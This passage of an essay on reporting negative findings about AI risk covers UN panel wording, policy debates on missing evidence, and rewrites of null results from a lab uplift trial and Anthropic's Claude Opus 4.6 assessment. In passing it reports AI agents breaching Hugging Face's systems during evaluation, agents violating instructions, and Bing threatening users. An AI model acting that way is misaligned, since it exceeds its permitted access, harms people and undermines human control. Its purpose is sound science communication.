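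The panel did not adopt calibrated language for its main findings either. It wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. Taken literally, the second statement would be true even if the chance of a violation were one in a billion. The panel then reported growing evidence of agents already violating instructions, which is much more informative.

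Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, as saying similarly that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A Reuters headline in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), stayed close to the panel's wording. The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* apparently garbled Bengio's sentence by presenting science as what AI could harm.

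The panel had little time to develop a scale. Its members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. They will have another chance in the next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

In September 2026 the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Stating both points helps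 prevent readers from drawing either an alarming or a reassuring conclusion from the brief.

The incident does not necessarily contradict the February statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, because people stopped the agents and the February definition covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The February edition also covered evidence published before December 2025, so "current" probably referred to older systems.

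Some of the panel's members worried about the public reaction. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, who wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they don't and thought "investing in fear is not that helpful".

### The case for waiting

In the United States, the evidence dilemma became a dispute about whether missing evidence is a reason to delay AI rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who thought it was.

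Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. There is a good argument for this. Fraud is already illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and if a chatbot gives an attacker nothing that a search engine doesn't, restricting it makes it less useful to its other users and protects nobody. A study that tests what people can do with AI, but not what they can do without it, cannot show whether a new rule would help.

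Casado's condition is hard to meet, however, because it requires someone to measure the marginal risk. For biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues describe studies of this risk as rare, expensive, and limited by law and ethics. Companies also hold much of the relevant information. If nobody has to run the studies or publish them, governments could wait indefinitely for evidence they could have obtained by asking.

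Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, made a similar argument about discrimination by AI, saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Arguing from missing evidence is more reasonable here, because discrimination would be happening now and researchers can look for it. If many good studies had found none, that would be evidence of absence, but researchers have found some. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which language models trained to avoid openly offensive statements still associated groups of people with different words and ideas. Such findings are compatible with Helberg's claim that the evidence isn't "massive", but the disagreement is then about how much discrimination justifies a rule.

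The argument from missing evidence is weakest for disasters that nobody expected to have happened yet. In 2024 members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety, partly because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties. The bill's supporters were worried mainly about future models. Mass casualties by 2024 were unlikely whether or not those models would be dangerous, so their absence hardly favoured either side.

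*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, makes a more careful case. They want "a high evidentiary standard" for risks that lead to "highly committal policy", meaning rules that are costly or hard to reverse. A government that bans something on weak evidence may be unable to undo the damage. They propose four milestones: a classification of AI risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them.

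### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that governments which demand a lot of evidence before acting may prevent themselves from getting it. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

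They propose 15 goals, including whistleblower protection and requirements to register advanced models, report serious incidents, assess risks and allow outside assessments. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 and the United Kingdom one.

Casper and colleagues' best argument is that companies have reasons not to produce the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. They also quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If engineers follow this advice, a search of the company's files would find little even if the product were dangerous.

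A record of success can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. The whole shuttle fleet had completed 24 flights by then, and even that record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight, at the 95% confidence level.

A government might want evidence about a danger even if the danger is too improbable to justify a ban. Suppose it sees a 4% chance that a type of AI system will cause a disaster costing 1,000 units. A ban would cost 100 units and prevent 90% of the damage. That is only 36 units on average, so the ban isn't worth imposing. Now suppose a reporting rule would reveal the danger nine times out of ten if it existed, and would never raise a false alarm. The government would have a 3.6% chance of discovering the danger, and a ban would then save 800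 units after its own cost. The reporting rule is therefore worth up to about 29 units. If the evidence came too late half the time, the rule would be worth about 14.

The value of a reporting rule thus depends on the quality and timing of the reports. A developer can file a risk assessment based on a weak test, and officials may misread an accurate assessment, as reporters did when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as high-risk without definitive evidence. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering too many systems "practically negligible", but outside assessments cost far more than registration. Casper and colleagues also want courts to compare developers' documents, so that companies compete to be safer. That may be desirable, but it would go beyond informing governments to changing how companies behave.

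Other parts of Casper and colleagues' argument are weaker. They ask readers to match three pleas for more evidence to the debates on tobacco, climate change and AI. The pleas are strikingly similar, but people who are right that the evidence is weak would use much the same words. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of Bommasani's group had industry affiliations that the article did not list. This is a good reason to check the group's argument, but not to think it wrong.

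### When missing evidence justifies anything

If a lack of evidence is a reason to act, it seems to be a reason to act against every imaginable danger. Nobody can prove that an AI model, a new crop or a new vaccine will never cause a catastrophe. Precautions have unproven dangers too. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions on AI in cybersecurity could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security. A government that had to avoid every harm it could not rule out could therefore neither impose such restrictions nor do without them.

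Very large harms make the problem worse. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths equals 1,000 expected deaths. Someone who can describe a large enough disaster could use this arithmetic to justify almost any expense, even if the probability was a guess.

Missing evidence never raises the probability of a danger, so anyone who proposes a precaution must explain why the danger was probable enough to matter in the first place. They might point to a base rate, a known mechanism or early signs in existing systems. Without any of these, the case for spending public money to prevent an imagined disaster is much weaker, however terrible the disaster would be.

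In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) defends rules that produce evidence and uses the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. She doesn't need the slogan, which would apply equally well to any imagined danger. She then makes a better argument, that a warning of risk from "our best theories" is enough to justify a thorough investigation. Here she gives a reason to take the risk seriously and proposes a response in proportion to it.

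### Probability and action

The two sides disagree less about the evidence than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for both editions of the International AI Safety Report, although contributors did not have to endorse every sentence. Two people can work on the same summary of the evidence and still want different rules, because the choice of rule also depends on how bad the harm would be, how burdensome each precaution is, and whether a government can reverse that precaution. In the calculation above, a 4% probability of harm was too low to justify a ban but high enough to justify a light reporting rule.

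Some common phrases combine the answers to both questions. "Likely enough to merit attention" gives a decision about priorities but not the probability behind it. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 similarly acknowledged that AI's risks might justify the precaution but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Evidence about the risks could not settle whether the precaution was justified without a judgment about how much burden was worth accepting for protection.

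Separate sentences would keep the questions apart. If a survey supported the figures, Bengio's team could write, "Some experts put the chance of losing control of AI by 2035 below 1%, and others put it above 10%. Few studies bear on the question." A government could then write, "We will require developers to report incidents, because reporting is cheap and worthwhile even if the chance is only 1%. We will not restrict sales unless the evidence becomes stronger." An opponent who thinks a rule would cost too much even if the chance of disaster were 10% should say so, because more evidence that the chance is 10% would not change their mind.

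## How to word a negative finding

A government that separates its estimate of a risk from its decision about the risk must still word the estimate well. The earlier cases suggest how, because their meaning changed at different points. In the table, detection power is a rough judgement unless the entry has a figure.

| Case | What was searched | Detection power | Sentence published | How people read it | Where the meaning changed |
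|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden AI progress, 2018 | Eleven arguments | Unknown | "We do not know of seemingly compelling arguments" | A takedown of the case for a jump | The sentence |
| Extreme weather, 2021 | Climate records | Low for rare events | White cells for "not emerged" | Most extremes have not changed | The table, then reports citing it |
| Iran, 2007 | Secret intelligence on weapons work | Moderate | "Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program" | Iran is no longer a nuclear threat | The sentence |
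| BSE, 1989 | Mostly the record of scrapie in sheep | Near zero for human cases | Human illness is "most unlikely" | Beef is safe | Officials' summaries, then time |
| COVID-19 immunity, 2020 | Nothing, as no study existed | Zero | "currently no evidence" | Recovery gives no protection | The sentence |
| Attack plans, 2024 | Plans by 12 teams | About 50% for a one-point gain | "no statistically significant difference" | AI does not increase the risk | Press release and newsletter |
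| Emergent abilities, 2024 | 20 models on 22 tasks | Low for complex reasoning | "no evidence for the emergence of reasoning abilities" | AI is no existential threat | Press release |
| Software developers, 2025 | 246 tasks by 16 people | Not applicable (it found a slowdown) | Early-2025 AI tools added 19% to their time | AI slows developers down | Headlines, then time |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Proxy tests in biology | Not stated | No "definitive evidence" | The model can help make bioweapons | News reports |
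| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Saturated tests and 16 employees | Low | "none of the participants believed" it met the threshold | The risk is very low | The company's own summary |
| Laboratory novices, 2026 | 153 people over eight weeks | 36% for a doubling of the odds | "did not substantially increase" completion | Several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat | The abstract |

The institution's own wording encouraged the mistake in five of these cases: Iran, COVID-19 immunity, attack plans, emergent abilities and Claude Opus 4.6. For BSE and the developer trial, the limits were easy to see, but officials and headline writers left them out. For sudden progress, extreme weather and ChatGPT agent, the institution and its readers share the blame, because the wording was defensible but easy to misread.

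The reaction in the table to the laboratory trial was reasonable. It comes from a METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran the trial. The result surprised most experts, partly because so few people succeeded even without AI, so those experts had reason to lower their estimates whether or not the models helped.

People tend to write about misunderstandings that caused trouble, so these cases don't show how often negative findings mislead readers. But they do show that authors can prevent many of the mistakes, especially by checking their own summaries and press releases, and that a limit is easy to lose if it comes after the finding.

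### Six parts

A full report of a negative finding should contain six things. The evidence for them varies in strength.

1. The question the authors actually answered. RAND scored written plans, but its readers wanted to know about attacks. If the question was narrower than the one readers care about, the narrower question belongs in the sentence. This advice rests on cases like RAND's and on judgement.

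2. What the authors searched, and when. In the experiment about Laura's unopened letters, listeners inferred less when they knew that she had checked only some of them, though not everyone adjusted enough. The case for including the date comes from findings that people went on quoting after developers had replaced the models.

3. The chance that the search would have found the thing. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, gave 6,489 people in the UK an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Those who read that the evidence was of low or uncertain quality trusted the estimate less and were less willing to use it. Those who read that it was of high quality responded about the same as those who read nothing about quality. So readers who hear nothing about the quality of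 a search may well assume that it was good. The experiments tested an estimate, however, and not an empty search.

4. The authors' probability, as a number beside the word. Experiments support this part best. Readers in 24 countries understood the IPCC's terms better with numbers beside them, and most people in another experiment used "unlikely" for an outcome that no climate model had produced. Authors who have not estimated a probability should write that they haven't.

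5. What the finding does not show. METR's list of six non-claims is the best example, but the news reports mostly kept the two that also appeared in ordinary sentences in the introduction. This is weak evidence that disclaimers work, and somewhat better evidence about where to put them.

6. What would change the conclusion. This part rests on judgement alone. It makes a conclusion easier to check later, as AI Impacts' lists did, but none of the experiments described here tested whether readers use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives an example of how specific it can be. Forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, this would go with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

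Few readers will see all six parts, so authors also need one sentence that is accurate when quoted alone. It should begin with the limit or the uncertain verdict, because people often repeat only the first half of it.

### Rewriting the AI Impacts sentence

AI Impacts had most of the six parts on its page in 2018, but they were scattered. The group could have put them together like this:

> We asked whether AI progress will jump by more than about ten years' worth at once around the arrival of AGI. By February 2018 we had collected eleven arguments that it will. None convinces us, but we have not investigated the one about AlphaZero, a game-playing program. We have probably missed some arguments, because people often explain their reasons only in conversation. We do not know how likely we were to find a sound argument if one exists. We have not estimated the probability of a jump in AI progress.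 Jumps this large seem rare in other technologies, where we have verified about five and are still counting. None of this shows that AI progress will be slow, because it could become very fast without a jump. We would think a jump more likely if recent AI progress turned out to include a large one, on a measure people had already been trying to improve. We would also change our minds if intelligence proved to be an unusually simple invention and simple inventions proved to cause jumps.

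The conditions in the last paragraph are AI Impacts' own, and the page lists others. One is historical data showing that technologies that eventually become valuable tend to "start high", meaning their first versions already do very well on some important measure. AI Impacts wrote that it had not specifically searched for such a pattern.

A one-sentence version could read "It is an open question whether AI progress will jump suddenly, because none of the eleven arguments we had collected by February 2018 convinces us, but we have probably missed some."

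This version includes no probability because AI Impacts did not give one. It also leaves out "extremely low", which readers could easily take as a forecast for AI. After its larger count in 2020, AI Impacts could have added a figure for a typical measure of progress.

### Rewriting a null trial

For the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues published nearly everything the form requires, including a probability. Their model of all five tasks put the chance that LLMs increased completion of the three core tasks at 77.8%. Its best estimate was that people with LLMs were 1.32 times as likely to finish, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A full report could read:

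> We asked whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work of making a virus. From June to August 2025, we gave 77 beginners AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Four people with the models completed the three core tasks, and five without them did. So few people succeeded that we had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In an analysis we chose after seeing the results, there is a 78% probability that the models helped at least slightly. The benefit could be anything from none to slightly more than a doubling of the success rate. We did not test experienced biologists or newer models, and our participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. We would change our conclusion if a repeat of this trial found a larger benefit, such as 15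 percentage points.

The 15-point figure comes from the METR post, which uses it as an example of a larger effect, not as an agreed limit. The trial's organisers would have to decide whether it is the right limit.

The one-sentence version could be: "Too few of the 153 beginners in our trial succeeded for us to tell whether AI models from mid-2025 help with the laboratory work of making a virus, but the models probably did not triple the success rate."

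This sentence leaves out the 78% because a headline quoting it would almost certainly omit that Hong and colleagues chose the analysis afterwards. "78% chance that AI helps beginners make viruses" would be as misleading as "AI does not help". Their public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is already fairly good. It reports no "statistically significant advantage" on "our most demanding measure", then a positive trend. But readers who don't know the technical meaning of "significant" could still take the first statement to mean any advantage was too small to matter.

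The sentence should also specify laboratory work. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with LLMs did significantly better than novices with only the internet on biology tasks done on a computer, and outperformed experts. A writer could easily shorten the laboratory result to "AI does not help novices with biology", which would be false.

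### Rewriting "threshold not reached"

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research is a harder case, because the evidence was weaker than the verdict. Using only what Anthropic and METR reported, the company could have written:

> We asked whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. For our decision in February 2026, we used automated tests and a survey of 16 employees. Most of the tests had become too easy to be informative. Fifteen employees put the chance below 50%, four of them after we asked them to clarify their answers, and one did not answer directly. We do not have a more precise estimate. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, so these results do not show that the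 chance is small. They also do not show whether the model is already speeding up our research.

This version lacks the sixth part, which only Anthropic could supply. If employees could answer with any percentage, the company could name a survey result that would lead it to add safeguards. It should also state its decision in a separate sentence, since it could reasonably add safeguards at a probability well below 50%.

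A report could state a negative finding in one sentence: "In February 2026, 15 of the 16 employees we surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably could not replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but we have not shown that it cannot."

A shorter label such as Google DeepMind's "CCL not reached" would be acceptable if a number and the main test always appeared beside it. Without them, the label can lose its meaning as models improve. According to METR, until recently companies could help rule out biological risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks. A developer can still write "not reached" for other reasons, but readers need to know what has replaced the old evidence.

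When a laboratory trial replaces a saturated test, its results will often come late. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and AI companies released four new leading models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months, separately from releases, and deciding in advance which results would call for stronger safeguards. Until trial results are available, a developer could write "not yet tested in a laboratory", which is more informative than a verdict based on a saturated test.

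### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many scientists and officials fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

In one version of the first experiment, people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average change in trust across the four online experiments, compared with stating no uncertainty. Changes are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect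 and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range hardly affected trust in the source. It slightly reduced trust in the number, which is reasonable, because the number was less certain than it would have seemed without the range. The vague statement reduced trust in both by more. That may not be because it used words instead of numbers, since it also left out how much higher or lower the figure could be. On the BBC website, adding "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in either the figure or the statisticians.

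AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of this research concludes that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine", but the group's own sentence about sudden progress contains none.

A much larger survey gives better evidence that any loss of trust is small. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the source by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.01. That interval excludes any loss large enough to worry about. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust by 0.12 points, which is also small.

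Reviews of the wider research have found similar results. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found "no overall effect". Twenty-three of the studies individually found none, although a count of null results proves little if the studies were small. Most of the 28 also used invented situations. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (−0.12). Writers reporting both might therefore begin with what they don't know and then describe who disagrees.

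The effect may also depend on whether the evidence fits what the reader already believes, as Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) report in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. But in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, attitudes to immigration did not change how people responded to uncertainty.

Most of this research measures trust immediately after people read a statement. But a negative finding can do more harm later, if it turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's announcement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. Some versions admitted uncertainty, and some of those explained it, for example by noting that few people had received the vaccine yet. All participants then learned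 that the announcement was wrong. Trust in the authority fell less among people who had read about the uncertainty.

This experiment comes closest to a report of finding no danger, but it has limits. Charlotte Dries calls the set-up "very artificial" in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), and her participants were mostly young and educated. She also accepts that being too open carries "a real danger", since some people have deliberately used scientific uncertainty to create distrust in climate science.

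*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) found a similar benefit with 328 people in the UK. Half read that a vaccine was 60% effective, and half that it was between 50% and 70% effective. Both groups trusted the government representative equally at first. When they learned that the true figure was nearer 40%, the group given the single figure lost more trust, by about a third of a standard deviation. That group had also read firmer promises about ending restrictions, so the range may not explain the whole difference. But 40% was outside the range too, which suggests that admitting uncertainty can help even if the stated range is too narrow.

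Authors may also benefit from admitting a weakness before critics find it. In *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Torres Vera summarises an experiment in which researchers seemed more objective when they disclosed uncertainty themselves, while people trusted the study less when outside scientists raised it.

### Other objections

Some officials complain that hedged reports are useless, and they are right when a report offers only words such as "could" and "may". The six parts require authors to commit to specific claims. Writing "we had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling" instead of "results were inconclusive" gives an official a reason to pay for a larger trial. The separate sentence about what to do can still give a yes or no to an official who needs one.

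The objection that numbers suggest false precision is partly right too. A sample of sixteen employees is too small to justify an estimate of 7.3%. But a range of "between 1% and 20%" shows how uncertain the authors are, and it may be precise enough if a safeguard is worth having even at 1%. Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the problem, as Sherman Kent discovered with the phrase "a serious possibility".

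However, readers may not understand what a wide range implies. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of their ranges, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. Authors should therefore explain in words what a range includes, as in "the benefit could be anything from none to slightly more than a doubling".

People often ignore disclaimers, so the limit of a negative finding belongs in the main clause, not in an appendix. Some editors will cut it anyway. But RAND and the University of Bath made the boldest claims about their studies in their own publicity, where no outside editor had cut anything.

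The last objection is that "cannot rule out" is true of almost anything. The phrase is still informative if the authors would not have written it about an older or weaker model. Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4 passes this test, because the company had ruled out the same risk for all its earlier models. If a company writes "cannot rule out" about every dangerous model and one in five harmless ones, a reader who gave a model a 10% chance of being dangerous should raise that to about 36% on seeing the phrase. If the company writes it about every model, she should stay at 10%. Authors can make the phrase informative by naming a model or a risk that they have ruled out.

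### When to write a plain no

Sometimes the right sentence is "X is false" or "the treatment does not work". A confident negative needs either positive evidence against the claim or a search that would almost certainly have succeeded if the claim were true. If engineers have shown that a model cannot reach the file containing its trained parameters, they should write that it cannot copy itself out of that system. "We found no evidence that it can" would make readers worry about something the engineers have ruled out. The virology paper titled "Absence of evidence" made the same mistake, since it reported a strong search for XMRV.

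A search needs to be stronger when a mistaken "no" would do more harm. If the ability is writing good sonnets, a search that lowers its probability from 30% to 4% is enough for a plain "no". If the ability is designing a new biological weapon, the authors might want the probability below 0.1%, and getting there from 30% would take a detection power of about 99.8%. So far, no test described in a developer's safety report comes with evidence that it is that good.

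A study that is inconclusive on one question can still support a confident negative answer to another. The laboratory trial did not settle whether AI models help beginners, but 73 of the 77 people who had the models failed to complete the core tasks. At the 95% confidence level, the true success rate for people like them could be at most about 13%. Hong and colleagues could therefore write, without hedging, "Most beginners could not complete these tasks in eight weeks, even with the AI models of mid-2025." That is reassuring about the average beginner, but much less so if one success among many attempts would be enough to cause a disaster.
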